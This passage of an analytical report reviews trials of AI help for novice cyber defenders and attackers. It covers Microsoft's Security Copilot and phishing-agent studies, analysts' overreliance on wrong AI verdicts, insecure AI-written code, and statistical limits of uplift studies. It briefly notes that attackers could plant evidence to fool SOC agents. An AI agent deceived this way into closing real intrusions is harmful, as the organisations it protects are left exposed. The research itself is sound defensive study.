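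So he probably wouldn't qualify for the most restricted models unless the program made an exception for small organizations. This is an inference from the purpose of vetting, and a program that checked only identity and employment might well admit him.

It is less clear that the administrator would gain much from getting access. The strongest agents are especially good at finding unknown flaws in software, but a small company typically uses software that others wrote and can't repair it. If an agent found a flaw in the company's accounting program, the administrator would have to report it and wait for the vendor's update.

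He can install updates, restrict access, configure systems properly and keep logs, which are the basics that AISI recommends. A public model can explain all of these, and there is little reason for it to refuse. If his company does write its own software, he could also start by having an ordinary coding agent review it. When AISI looked for weaknesses in its own research platform, having a commercially available agent review the source code took the least human effort of the methods it used.

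Small organizations may gain more from vetted access indirectly, when software makers and security suppliers use the strongest models and pass on the fixes. A central team can also do the work for many organizations at once. *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre is exploring how to use frontier models to defend systems across government. Private firms and charities would need a similar arrangement with a supplier. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that hospitals and schools may struggle to keep up even as better defenses become available.

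Restricting the strongest models probably protects well-defended organizations more than small ones. In RAND's retest, public models were enough to break into vulnerable systems that nobody was defending, so a novice attacker doesn't need the best agent to threaten a company months behind on its updates.

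## How much does AI help novice defenders, and where does it mislead them?

In Microsoft's trials on tasks that suited the tool, AI raised the accuracy of inexperienced defenders by about a third. But in another Microsoft trial, analysts who could see an AI agent's verdicts missed far more of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared than analysts who couldn't. Companies that sell these tools ran or paid for most of the research, and much of it tested people who already worked in security.

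### Microsoft's novices and professionals

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) provides the main comparison of novices and professionals. It describes two randomized trials of Security Copilot, an AI assistant that Microsoft builds into its security software. In October 2023, Microsoft tested 149 novices. It required no security expertise and paid them at the rate for basic IT skills, so they resembled interns or new hires. In December 2023 and January 2024, it tested 147 professionals from a staffing agency that provides security services to large companies. Three-quarters of them had at least five years' experience.

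In each trial, a random half of the participants could use Copilot. Everyone used Microsoft's software to investigate simulated attacks, including a ransomware attack and a fraud run from a hijacked mailbox. They answered multiple-choice questions, worth up to 15 points in total, about what the attacker's scripts did, what had happened and how to respond. They also wrote a summary of the incident.

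| Score out of 15 | Without Copilot | With Copilot | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 7.15 | 9.67 | 35% |
| Professionals | 9.07 | 9.74 | 7% |
| Gap | 1.92 | 0.07 | |

On these figures, Copilot almost eliminated the gap between novices and professionals. Novices with Copilot scored higher than professionals without it. A ceiling effect can't explain the professionals' small gain, because they were still more than five points short of a perfect score.

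The time savings were similar, at 26% for novices and 23% for professionals. These figures are estimates of how much longer people without Copilot would have needed to match the accuracy of people with it. The researchers adjusted for accuracy because many novices without Copilot seem to have given up and guessed, which is quick. Novices with Copilot actually finished only about 5 minutes sooner, although they believed it had saved them 38 minutes.

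### Why the vanishing gap may mislead

Random assignment makes the gain within each trial credible, but the gap between the gains is less certain because Microsoft ran the two trials separately, with different people. Something besides skill seems to have differed between the trials. When a language model checked each written summary for 15 key facts, it found an average of 5.89 in those by novices without Copilot and only 4.67 in those by professionals without Copilot.

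Professionals with years of experience should not do worse than beginners at this. They may have written more briefly, made less effort, or struggled without their usual tools, which the trial took away. If something like this also lowered their multiple-choice scores, the true gap without AI was larger than 1.92 points.

The scores for the three multiple-choice parts are also puzzling.

| Part (out of 5) | Novices, without → with Copilot | Professionals, without → with Copilot |
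|---|---|---|
| Analyzing scripts | 2.87 → 3.84 | 3.54 → 3.97 |
| Establishing the facts | 2.88 → 3.59 | 3.15 → 3.13 |
| Choosing a response | 2.70 → 3.87 | 2.95 → 2.97 |

The scores for the parts add up to more than the published totals. With Copilot, they come to 11.30 for novices and 10.07 for professionals, which would put the novices 1.23 points ahead instead of 0.07 behind. Microsoft dropped people who scored worse than random guessing and may have dropped different people from different parts, but the white paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. I trust the finding that novices gained more, but not that they ended up level with the professionals.

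It is also odd that novices using Copilot did so much better at choosing a response than professionals using it. Perhaps the professionals overruled correct advice, or perhaps the questions suited people who simply accepted Copilot's answer.

The tasks also favored Copilot, since each of the four corresponded to one of its features. Edelman and colleagues expect it to help less in real work, where someone first has to figure out what needs investigating. Participants could also paste Copilot's summary into their answers, which helps to explain why novices with Copilot included 80% more key facts. The grading model wasn't instructed to look for claims that the evidence didn't support. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies Microsoft's research as a vendor's unblinded evaluation of its own product.

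### Administrators with security duties

Many novice defenders are IT administrators, and Microsoft has tested them as well. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) report results for 181 freelancers whom Microsoft hired online. The participants had to work out why users couldn't log in, what certain device policies would do and why devices had broken company rules. Those with Copilot scored 34.5% higher (6.97 out of 11, compared with 5.18 for those without it) and took 29.8% less time after the same kind of adjustment for accuracy.

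The trial probably understates how much AI helps compared with no AI. Participants could use any other tool, and a quarter of those without Copilot said they had used another AI, mostly ChatGPT.

Nearly a third of the participants had at most a year of experience managing logins, and about half had at most a year managing devices. Bono and Xu split each group at three years of experience.

| Effect of Copilot | Up to 3 years' experience | More than 3 years |
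|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on login problems | +57% | +43% |
| Accuracy on device tasks | +34% | +16% |
| Time saved on login problems | 50% | 45% |
| Time saved on device tasks | 13% | 30% |

The less experienced participants gained more in three of the four rows, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The same improvement in score is also a larger percentage gain for people who start lower. The trial is therefore consistent with AI narrowing the gap between less and more experienced administrators, but it adds little evidence for this.

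Copilot's benefit depended more clearly on the kind of question. When they had to answer in their own words, Copilot users reported about two and a half times as many relevant facts as people without it. On multiple-choice questions, their accuracy gain was only 12%, which could be due to chance, and they were slower. Copilot seems to have helped most with collecting facts scattered across logs and settings, which is a large part of the job for an administrator who doesn't know where to look.

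A newer trial tested an agent that proposes rules about who may log in and under what conditions. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, gave 162 administrators four tasks and let about half of them see the agent's suggestions. Accuracy was 48% higher with the agent, and adjusted time was 43% lower.

With the agent, administrators improved most at finding which recommended protections were missing from a small organization's system. Their average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both overlooked gaps and false alarms, so they still did this important job rather badly.

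This trial can't show how much an agent helps beginners. Only five participants had less than a year's experience, and all five happened to be in the group with the agent. The researchers also did not measure whether people relied on the agent too much.

### A trial for another vendor

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, ran the largest trial of SOC work outside Microsoft. In July and August 2025 it randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience to investigate two alerts, either by hand or with an agent from Dropzone AI. The first alert concerned unauthorized access to stored files, and the second concerned a series of failed logins. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) reported that people with the agent were 45% faster and 22% more accurate on the first alert, and 61% faster and 29% more accurate on the second.

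The accuracy figures are uncertain. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports accuracy of 97% with the agent and 86% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 81% on the second, which would be relative improvements of only 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures may come from different measures, but the smaller ones suggest that the agent mostly saved time.

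Dropzone AI says it commissioned the study. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges the company's support but says the company had no influence on the content. The Alliance's announcement doesn't break the results down by experience, so the trial adds to the evidence that AI helps analysts in general, but doesn't show whether it helps novices.

People can accept a wrong answer from an AI with ordinary confidence, so a test for overreliance has to include cases in which the AI is wrong. The article in Virtualization Review treats the participants' confidence as a sign that they didn't rely on the agent too much, because people with and without it felt about equally sure of their findings.

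### What analysts do with AI on the job

Data from real SOCs are weaker evidence of cause and effect, but they show what analysts choose to use AI for. The security company eSentire gave analysts in Ireland and Canada access to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024, and researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, analyzed the 3,090 questions that 45 of them asked. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) found that the analysts mostly wanted help understanding technical data and improving their writing. Only 4% of requests asked for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious (CSIRO, 2025).

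CSIRO takes this as a sign that analysts prefer to decide for themselves. That may be right, but the setup also discouraged them from asking for verdicts. The model had no connection to eSentire's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it would often have lacked the information needed to judge an alert.

The study provides little evidence about beginners. More than half of the participants did front-line triage, but everyone except three interns had three to five years' experience. Use was voluntary, and a few enthusiasts asked a large share of the questions. Singh and colleagues studied what people asked but didn't measure whether the answers made them better at their jobs.

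Microsoft has studied effects on performance using its customers' data. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), organizations that adopted Security Copilot resolved incidents 30% faster, though the improvement was statistically significant only in the third month. A follow-up, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), associates adoption with 23% fewer alerts per incident and 68% fewer reopened incidents. The 68% estimate fell to 19% and lost statistical significance when the researchers didn't filter the data.

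In both studies, the organizations chose whether to adopt Copilot. A company that buys a new security tool may also hire staff or reorganize its SOC at the same time, and the researchers acknowledge they couldn't rule out such changes as explanations. The data also describe whole organizations, so they can't show which analysts improved.

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers took jobs as SOC analysts while they built an AI agent for the team and watched colleagues use it. The paper also mentions a study of 18 analysts in which summaries written by AI alone left out critical details. A tool can also fail because people don't use it. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a case in which analysts made little use of an AI tool that explained its reasoning, and their accuracy did not improve.

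### The phishing trial

Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Many companies ask employees to report suspicious messages. An analyst, often a junior one, has to check each reported message, and most turn out to be harmless.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that does this sorting. The participants were 167 outside analysts, including 44 with less than a year's experience. Each judged 25 emails from a collection of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, and could earn more by being fast and accurate. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

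- **Control (52 analysts):** They saw the emails in random order, with no AI.
- **Blind (59 analysts):** The emails that the agent considered malicious came first, but the analysts didn't know that an AI had sorted them.
- **Aware (56 analysts):** They saw the emails in the same order as the blind group, along with the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each. Bono also told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

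The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono invented some mistakes to see how people would react. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged. For each false verdict, the aware group also saw an explanation that Bono had written so that nothing in the email obviously contradicted it.

| Email | What the analyst did | Control | Aware |
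|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Caught it | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Cleared it | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Flagged it too | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Missed it | 17% | 46% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows were statistically significant, probably because analysts who saw the agent's "not malicious" verdict tended to believe it. The verdict was usually right, so these analysts raised about four fewer false alarms over the 19 harmless emails the agent had correctly cleared. But they were almost three times as likely to miss a real threat when the verdict was wrong.

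Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email, so the 46% represents about 26 of 56 people, compared with about 9 of 52 in the control group. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true rate could be well above or below 46%. An agent's real mistakes might also be easier or harder to notice than the ones Bono invented.

### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

The trial's headline figure is that analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the agent. This assumes that the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless and analysts review only the rest, as in Microsoft's product at the time. Nobody in the trial worked that way, so Bono calculated the figure from how the aware group handled the emails at the front of the queue.

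Bono attributes 83% of the gain to analysts having fewer emails to read and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. In Bono's collection, about 12 in 100 reported emails were malicious. An analyst who opens only those 12 finds about eight times as many malicious emails per email opened as one who opens all 100, without being any better at recognizing them.

The 6.5-fold gain also depends on the agent making no mistakes. If 20% of reported emails are malicious and the agent is about 80% accurate, the gain falls to 3.1-fold, which is still large.

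Bono argues that analysts should leave the cleared emails alone, since they mostly agree with the agent anyway. I think this goes too far, because the aware group still caught 54% of the threats that the agent had supposedly cleared. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80 of them. The detection rates in the trial then imply these results:

| Way of working | Malicious emails caught, out of 100 |
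|---|---|
| Analysts review everything without the agent | 82 |
| Analysts review everything and see its verdicts | 81 |
| Analysts review only what it flags | 70 |

Automatically closing the emails the agent clears would let through about 11 more malicious emails than having analysts review everything with the agent's verdicts. Bono's own estimate compares automatic closing with working without the agent and adjusts for the analysts' experience. It puts the loss at only about 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. With a perfect agent, there would be no loss.

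Whether the time saved is worth the loss depends on what the organization would do otherwise. A bank with enough analysts could have someone review at least some of the cleared emails, preferably without seeing the verdict. A small company that doesn't check its employees' reports would be much better off catching 70 malicious emails out of 100 than none.

The trial doesn't show whether beginners are easier to mislead. Only 11 people in the aware group had less than a year's experience, and Bono doesn't report their results separately. Across the groups, the least experienced analysts caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than others, probably because junior staff check reported emails more often at work. Someone new to security may therefore be well practiced at this narrow task.

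### Do beginners accept wrong answers?

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a small CSIRO study, tested people with less security experience. In it, 34 people tried to identify phishing emails and 24 tried to spot intrusions in network traffic records, with help from a chat assistant in either the first or the second round. The phishing group had varied backgrounds. The intrusion group were computer scientists who were studying or researching security but had never done this task.

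| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails caught | 91% | 94% |
| Phishing alarms that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Intrusions caught | 59% | 75% |
| Intrusion alarms that were correct | 73% | 78% |

The gain was larger on intrusion detection, the less familiar task. People and AI together also did better on it than either did alone, since the model by itself caught only half of the intrusions. But each person judged only two samples alone and two with AI, always in that order, so some of the improvement may be practice, as in Meta's hacking experiment. The phishing part avoided this problem by varying the order.

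The study also found that the AI led people to correct a mistake in 14 phishing cases and 14 intrusion cases. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in three phishing cases and five intrusion cases, and ignored its correct advice in eight phishing cases and six intrusion cases. The AI therefore helped people considerably more often than it misled them, though they lost some of the benefit by not trusting it enough.

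The five intrusion cases are more worrying than they look. Tariq and colleagues classed 13% of the AI's responses on that task as wrong, which would be only about six if they counted one per session across the 48 sessions. If so, people who had started with the right answer followed nearly all the wrong responses. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that beginners rarely catch mistakes in a subject they don't know.

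People also paid attention to how sure the AI sounded. On the phishing task, the odds that someone followed the advice were almost five times as high when the assistant gave a definite answer, whether or not that answer was correct. A more experienced analyst would have other ways to judge the answer, such as checking whether the sender's address had appeared in earlier attacks.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security exercises to 21 master's students and let 10 of them use any language model they liked. The students with AI did better on routine questions. For example, 88% of them recognized one harmless email as harmless, compared with 18% of the students without AI. But their answers also became more alike, and those who scored lower on a questionnaire about coping with stress seemed more inclined to defer to the AI. With so few students, this last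 finding is little more than a hypothesis.

Similar answers are a problem when a company relies on a second person to catch the first one's mistakes. If two analysts each missed 17% of malicious emails independently, 3% would get past both, and that share would rise to 21% if each missed 46%. It would probably be higher still if both had read the same convincing explanation, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

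Security staff seem well aware of the danger of overreliance. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), based on interviews with 25 security operations center (SOC) practitioners, identifies it as a central concern. Most of the practitioners welcomed AI for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected it for core decisions such as detecting and analyzing attacks.

### Better agents or more careful analysts?

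A company can reduce the harm from overreliance by making analysts more skeptical or by making the AI more accurate. Recent work on agents suggests that the second approach could achieve more. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares ways of using a language model to investigate security alerts. With ordinary methods, the model missed 40.4% of attacks, often because it hadn't retrieved the evidence it needed. Asking the model to review its own work in the same session could add new errors.

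The researchers then changed the process in three ways:

1. The agent had to commit to an explicit explanation of the alert before any review.
2. A separate session, which didn't share the first one's reasoning, reviewed that explanation.
3. The agent needed stronger evidence to close an alert.

The share of missed attacks fell to 3.1%, with the same model, alerts and access to evidence. This test involved AI alone, but we can estimate how the result might apply to an analyst by using the miss rates from the phishing trial. Suppose 1,000 real attacks trigger alerts, and analysts check every alert that the agent closes.

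| | Old agent | Redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the agent wrongly closes | 404 | 31 |
| Still missed if analysts see the verdict (46%) | 186 | 14 |
| Still missed if analysts judge independently (17%) | 69 | 5 |

In this example, analysts who believed everything the redesigned agent told them would miss 31 attacks, less than half as many as independent analysts checking the old agent would miss. Beginners would benefit especially, because they wouldn't need to get better at spotting the agent's mistakes.

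The miss rates for emails may not apply to other alerts, and real attackers can adapt. An attacker who knows how an agent works might plant evidence to make an intrusion look innocent. The researchers warn that this could lead to wrong decisions, and they recommend human review when the stakes are high.

### Beginners who write code

Novice programmers also affect security, because attackers can exploit flaws in their code. Early studies disagreed about whether AI assistants made this worse. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues at Stanford University gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. People who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer flaws.

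*Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2023) found little harm from AI assistance. In the study, 58 students wrote a shopping-list program, and the rate of critical security bugs was at most 10% higher with AI. The tasks may explain some of the disagreement with Perry and colleagues, who chose problems that required security knowledge, such as encrypting a message. On problems like these, a beginner can easily accept a method that works but isn't safe. The shopping list mainly required careful handling of memory.

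Much of the later work tests models instead of people. Veracode, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, tested more than 100 language models for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* and found security flaws in 45% of the code samples. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested coding agents on 200 tasks from real software projects, chosen because human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities while doing them. In the best-known result, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code 61% of the time but secure, working code only about 10% of the time.

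These models are now well out of date, and neither study compared the models' code with what a beginner would have written alone. But code that works without being secure is a particular problem for novices, who can see that a program runs but may not notice a security flaw.

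## Why do the studies disagree, and can their numbers be compared?

The studies disagree largely because they tested different people on different tasks and counted success differently, so their headline gains can't be compared directly between attackers and defenders. Even the common finding that novices gain most may partly reflect how hard the tests were. The first table covers the main studies comparing people with and without AI, and the second gives their results.

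| Study | Side | Date | Type of AI | Sample | Who the novices were | Run or paid for by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | Defense | 2023–24 | Assistant | 296 | People with basic IT skills | Microsoft, on its own product |
| Wan and colleagues | Attack | 2024 | Chat assistant | 62 | Technical staff with no attack expertise | Meta, on its own model |
| Bono and Xu | Defense | 2024 | Assistant | 181 | Administrators with up to 3 years' experience | Microsoft, on its own product |
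| Basque and colleagues | Both | 2024–25 | Assistant | 48 | Self-described, averaging 2 years' experience | University researchers |
| Bono | Defense | 2025 | Agent | 167 | 44 analysts with under a year's experience | Microsoft, on its own product |
| Che and colleagues | Attack | 2025 models | AI-written code | 38 | Everyone | Researchers (workshop paper) |
| Hack The Box | Both | Nov 2025 | Agents | 1,078 teams | No separate group | A seller of security training |
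| Aguirre and colleagues | Attack | 2025–26 | Chat assistants | 157 | The lower of two skill tiers | RAND, for the UK government's AISI |

| Study | Outcome | Novices' gain | More skilled people's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | Multiple-choice score | 35% | 7% |
| Wan and colleagues | Phases of an attack completed | 22% | −6% |
| Bono and Xu | Accuracy on login and device tasks | 57% and 34% | 43% and 16% |
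| Basque and colleagues | Points for understanding, per minute | 98% | About zero |
| Bono | Malicious emails found per minute | Up to 6.5 times as many (all analysts) | Not separated |
| Che and colleagues | Steps completed | 0.88 steps | No skilled group |
| Hack The Box | Challenges solved | 3.2 times as many (all teams) | 1.7 times as many (top 5%) |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Finishing the easiest attack chain | 18 points | 5 points |

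### What counts as success

Microsoft's 35% is a relative increase, so it can't be compared directly with RAND's 18 points. Microsoft's novices earned 48% of the available points without AI and 64% with it, a rise of 17 percentage points, while its professionals gained 4 points. These gains are close to RAND's 18 and 5 points, but that similarity alone doesn't show that AI helps novice attackers and novice defenders equally.

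The Microsoft and RAND results shouldn't be compared directly, because Microsoft counted correct answers and RAND counted people who finished everything. Suppose a task has four independent steps, and AI raises the success rate at each step from 48% to 64%, as in Microsoft's quiz. The share of people who finish all four rises from about 5% to 17%. The same improvement is a gain of 17 points, or 35%, per step, but a gain of 12 points in the completion rate, which more than triples.

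The result of a single contest can also depend on which teams are counted. The advantage of NeuroGrid's AI teams falls from 3.2-fold to 1.7-fold among teams that solved at least one challenge (27% of challenges against 16%).

Measures of speed can favor novices because a fixed delay slows a quick worker by a larger percentage than a slow one. Microsoft's Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. On the shortest task, professionals with Copilot were 26% slower than those without it, and Edelman and colleagues think the loading time was partly responsible. Novices were 19% faster with Copilot on that task, though this could be due to chance.

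### Why the starting point matters

Equal improvements in ability don't produce equal gains in percentage points. Statisticians often measure ability in log-odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance gives odds of 1 and a 90% chance gives odds of 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Adding one unit of log-odds always multiplies a person's odds of success by about 2.7, but how much their success rate changes depends heavily on the rate they started with.

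| Success rate before | After one equal step | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

The same improvement therefore raises test scores most for people who start near the middle of the scale. Suppose AI improves everyone by exactly one step. On an easy task, where novices start at 50% and experts at 90%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 23. On a hard task, where novices start at 5% and experts at 50%, it grows from 45 points to 61. A researcher using the easy task would report skill compression, and one using the hard task would report that AI helps experts most, even though AI helped everyone equally.

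This could explain the whole difference between tiers in RAND's study. If novices went from 30% to 48% on the easiest chain and technical participants from 90% to 95%, both groups improved by about three-quarters of a step. These starting rates are assumptions, and if technical participants started nearer 60%, the novices really did improve more.

Microsoft's result is more robust. If we treat the average score as the chance of earning a point, novices improved by about 0.7 of a step and professionals by 0.2.

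Ratios also depend on the starting success rate. In NeuroGrid, the AI teams' average advantage was 2.4 times on "very easy" challenges, 3.9 on medium ones and 3.0 on hard ones. Hack The Box concludes that companies should give AI to mid-career staff first, assuming they mostly do medium-difficulty work. But the same step multiplies a 5% success rate by 2.5 and a 50% rate by less than 1.5, so some of the rise from very easy to medium challenges may reflect lower starting rates rather than more help from AI. The drop on hard challenges needs another explanation. AI teams failed three challenges completely, and each would have added a ratio of zero to its group's average.

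Contests can also become too easy to rank the best teams. According to Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team*, two teams solved every challenge in the company's 2024 business contest, three did in its 2025 successor, and 15 did in 2026. The challenges changed each year, so the increase isn't a reliable measure of progress. The 2026 scores also can't show which of those 15 teams was best or how much AI helped them.

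Log-odds are useful for checking whether a tool improved two groups equally, but less useful for judging harm. A rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 5% to 12.5% are about equal in log-odds, but the first adds far more successful attacks if the number of attempts is the same.

### How many people would it take?

An 18-point gain sounds large, but a trial with about 40 people in each group can easily miss it. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

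*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

Assuming RAND had about 40 people in each of its four groups, the 95% confidence interval around an 18-point gain, from 30% to 48%, would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. Even if the true gain was exactly 18 points, the trial would have had only about a 40% chance of producing a statistically significant result. It would have needed about 110 people per group to detect a gain of that size reliably.

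Comparing the two tiers is much harder. The difference to detect is only 13 points (18 minus 5), and chance affects all four groups.

| Question | Assumed success rates | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do novices gain? | 10% → 28% | About 70 | 140 |
| Do novices gain? | 30% → 48% | About 110 | 220 |
| Do novices gain more than technical people? | 30% → 48% and 90% → 95% | About 280 | 1,100 |
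| Do novices gain more than technical people? | 30% → 48% and 60% → 65% | About 430 | 1,700 |

RAND's trial would have needed seven to eleven times as many participants to test reliably for skill compression, so the "limited evidence" it found is about as much as a trial of its size could provide.

Small trials can also exaggerate the effects they find. With 40 people per group and the same starting rate, a gain would have to reach about 21 points to be statistically significant. A true 18-point gain would therefore be significant only if chance made it look larger.

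In the reverse-engineering experiment, Basque and colleagues found a significant improvement for novices (*p* = 0.03) but not for experts. Establishing that novices improved more than experts would require a direct test of the difference between the groups. With 24 people per tier, that test would be unlikely to detect a difference unless it was very large.

These trials stay small because they are expensive and skilled people are hard to recruit. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in security, biology and other fields. The median study had 110 participants. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025), Beltz, Doty and colleagues recruited only 19 or 20 skilled attackers for each of three experiments on bias in attackers' decisions. Each person spent two eight-hour days on a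 simulated company network.

### Who took part?

Researchers most want to study criminals, but criminals don't volunteer for trials, so the studies use students, IT workers and security professionals instead. Paskov and colleagues point out that these participants have different motives and constraints. A paid volunteer has little reason to keep trying after a failure, but also doesn't have to worry about arrest.

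The word "novice" also covers a wide range. Tang and colleagues' university contest had 12 people with "zero expertise" in the contest's subjects and 10 classed as novices, yet three-quarters of all the participants were studying computer science or cybersecurity. Some of Meta's novices, who could already use a Linux terminal, might have counted as technical participants at RAND.

Amazon researchers have proposed a partial remedy for tests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for non-experts. For chemistry, participants must have taken at least one college-level course but not finished a degree in the subject. A security trial could similarly require participants to be able to install software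 but exclude anyone who has worked in security.

Researchers also need to measure differences in skill with AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected a complete beginner to get little from a model at first, but perhaps much more after six months of practice. Most of the novices in Basque and colleagues' study already had such practice, so they may have gained more than ordinary beginners would.

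The control group affects a study's result as much as the group given AI does. In Microsoft's trial for IT administrators, a quarter of the control group had used another AI tool. If a quarter of a control group uses an equally good AI, a true gain of 18 points will be measured as 13.5. This problem will grow as search engines and office software include more AI, and as fewer people remember how they worked without it.

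### Who paid, and when?

Commercial interests probably make the defenders' gains look larger relative to the attackers'. Microsoft ran most of the defender trials to test products it sells, and the tasks in its Copilot trial suited the tool. Meta had an incentive to find only a small gain for novice attackers in its study, because a large one would have reflected badly on its own model, while RAND had no product to sell.

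The choice of task can make a large difference to the results even when a company reports everything honestly. Microsoft published unflattering results too, including how often analysts missed threats its agent had supposedly cleared.

Unpublished studies may also bias the public evidence. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. If developers are more likely to withhold trials that found large gains for attackers, the public evidence understates those gains, but outsiders can't check whether this is happening.

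The two trials are also hard to compare because they took place about two years apart. Microsoft tested novice defenders in October 2023, and RAND later tested novice attackers, who had much stronger models. The difference between the results could come from the side tested, the model, the task or the participants. A retest by Sperisen and colleagues showed that RAND's results were out of date within months.

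A model can even change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that, while designing a cybersecurity study, the team noticed that what was supposedly the same model was refusing more often. If such a change came halfway through a trial, early and late participants would have used different tools. Developers could prevent this by giving researchers access to a fixed version.

### Two biology trials with opposite results

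Two trials from another field show how much the type of task matters. Both compared novices who had access to leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with novices who had only the internet.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on computer-based work such as answering difficult questions and writing code. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts without AI on three of the four question sets where the two groups were compared, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The sample was small. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer coding tasks.

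*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Of the 77 novices with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The two results are compatible. Language models are good at answering written questions, and in Zhang and colleagues' trial the models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them. In the laboratory, people also had to handle equipment and judge by eye whether something had gone wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

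The laboratory trial also shows that the choice of outcome can hide progress. The AI group had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 tracked steps but did no better on the full sequence. Che and colleagues' trial and RAND's differ in much the same way.

Microsoft's quiz resembles the computer-based biology tasks, and RAND's attack chains resemble the laboratory work. Some of the defenders' apparent advantage may therefore come from the format of the test. A trial that asked novice defenders to contain a live intrusion from start to finish might find a gain much smaller than 35%.

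The laboratory result is a poor guide to what novice attackers can do with today's agents. A chatbot can't handle laboratory equipment for someone, but hacking happens on a computer, so an agent can take over the steps at which a novice fails, as it did in RAND's retest.

Hong and colleagues also had too few participants, even though they had planned their sample size. They expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which required about 75 people per group. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because the actual rate without AI was under 7%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

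### Experiments that come close

The nearest thing to a two-sided trial used agents instead of people. *Cybersecurity AI* describes 23 matches between two teams, each with one attacking and one defending agent, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The teams had 15 minutes to protect identical computers while breaking into each other's. Attackers got in 28.3% of the time, while the defenders' success rate depended on the definition:

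| What the defender had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fix at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Fix a flaw and keep the service fully available | 23.9% |
| Do both, with no intrusion | 15.2% |

Only the first rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. The stricter definitions are more realistic, since a shop gains little from a repair that takes its website offline. The matches were uneven because defenders started with full control of their computer, while attackers had only its network address. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that develops the agent software, urge defenders to adopt it.

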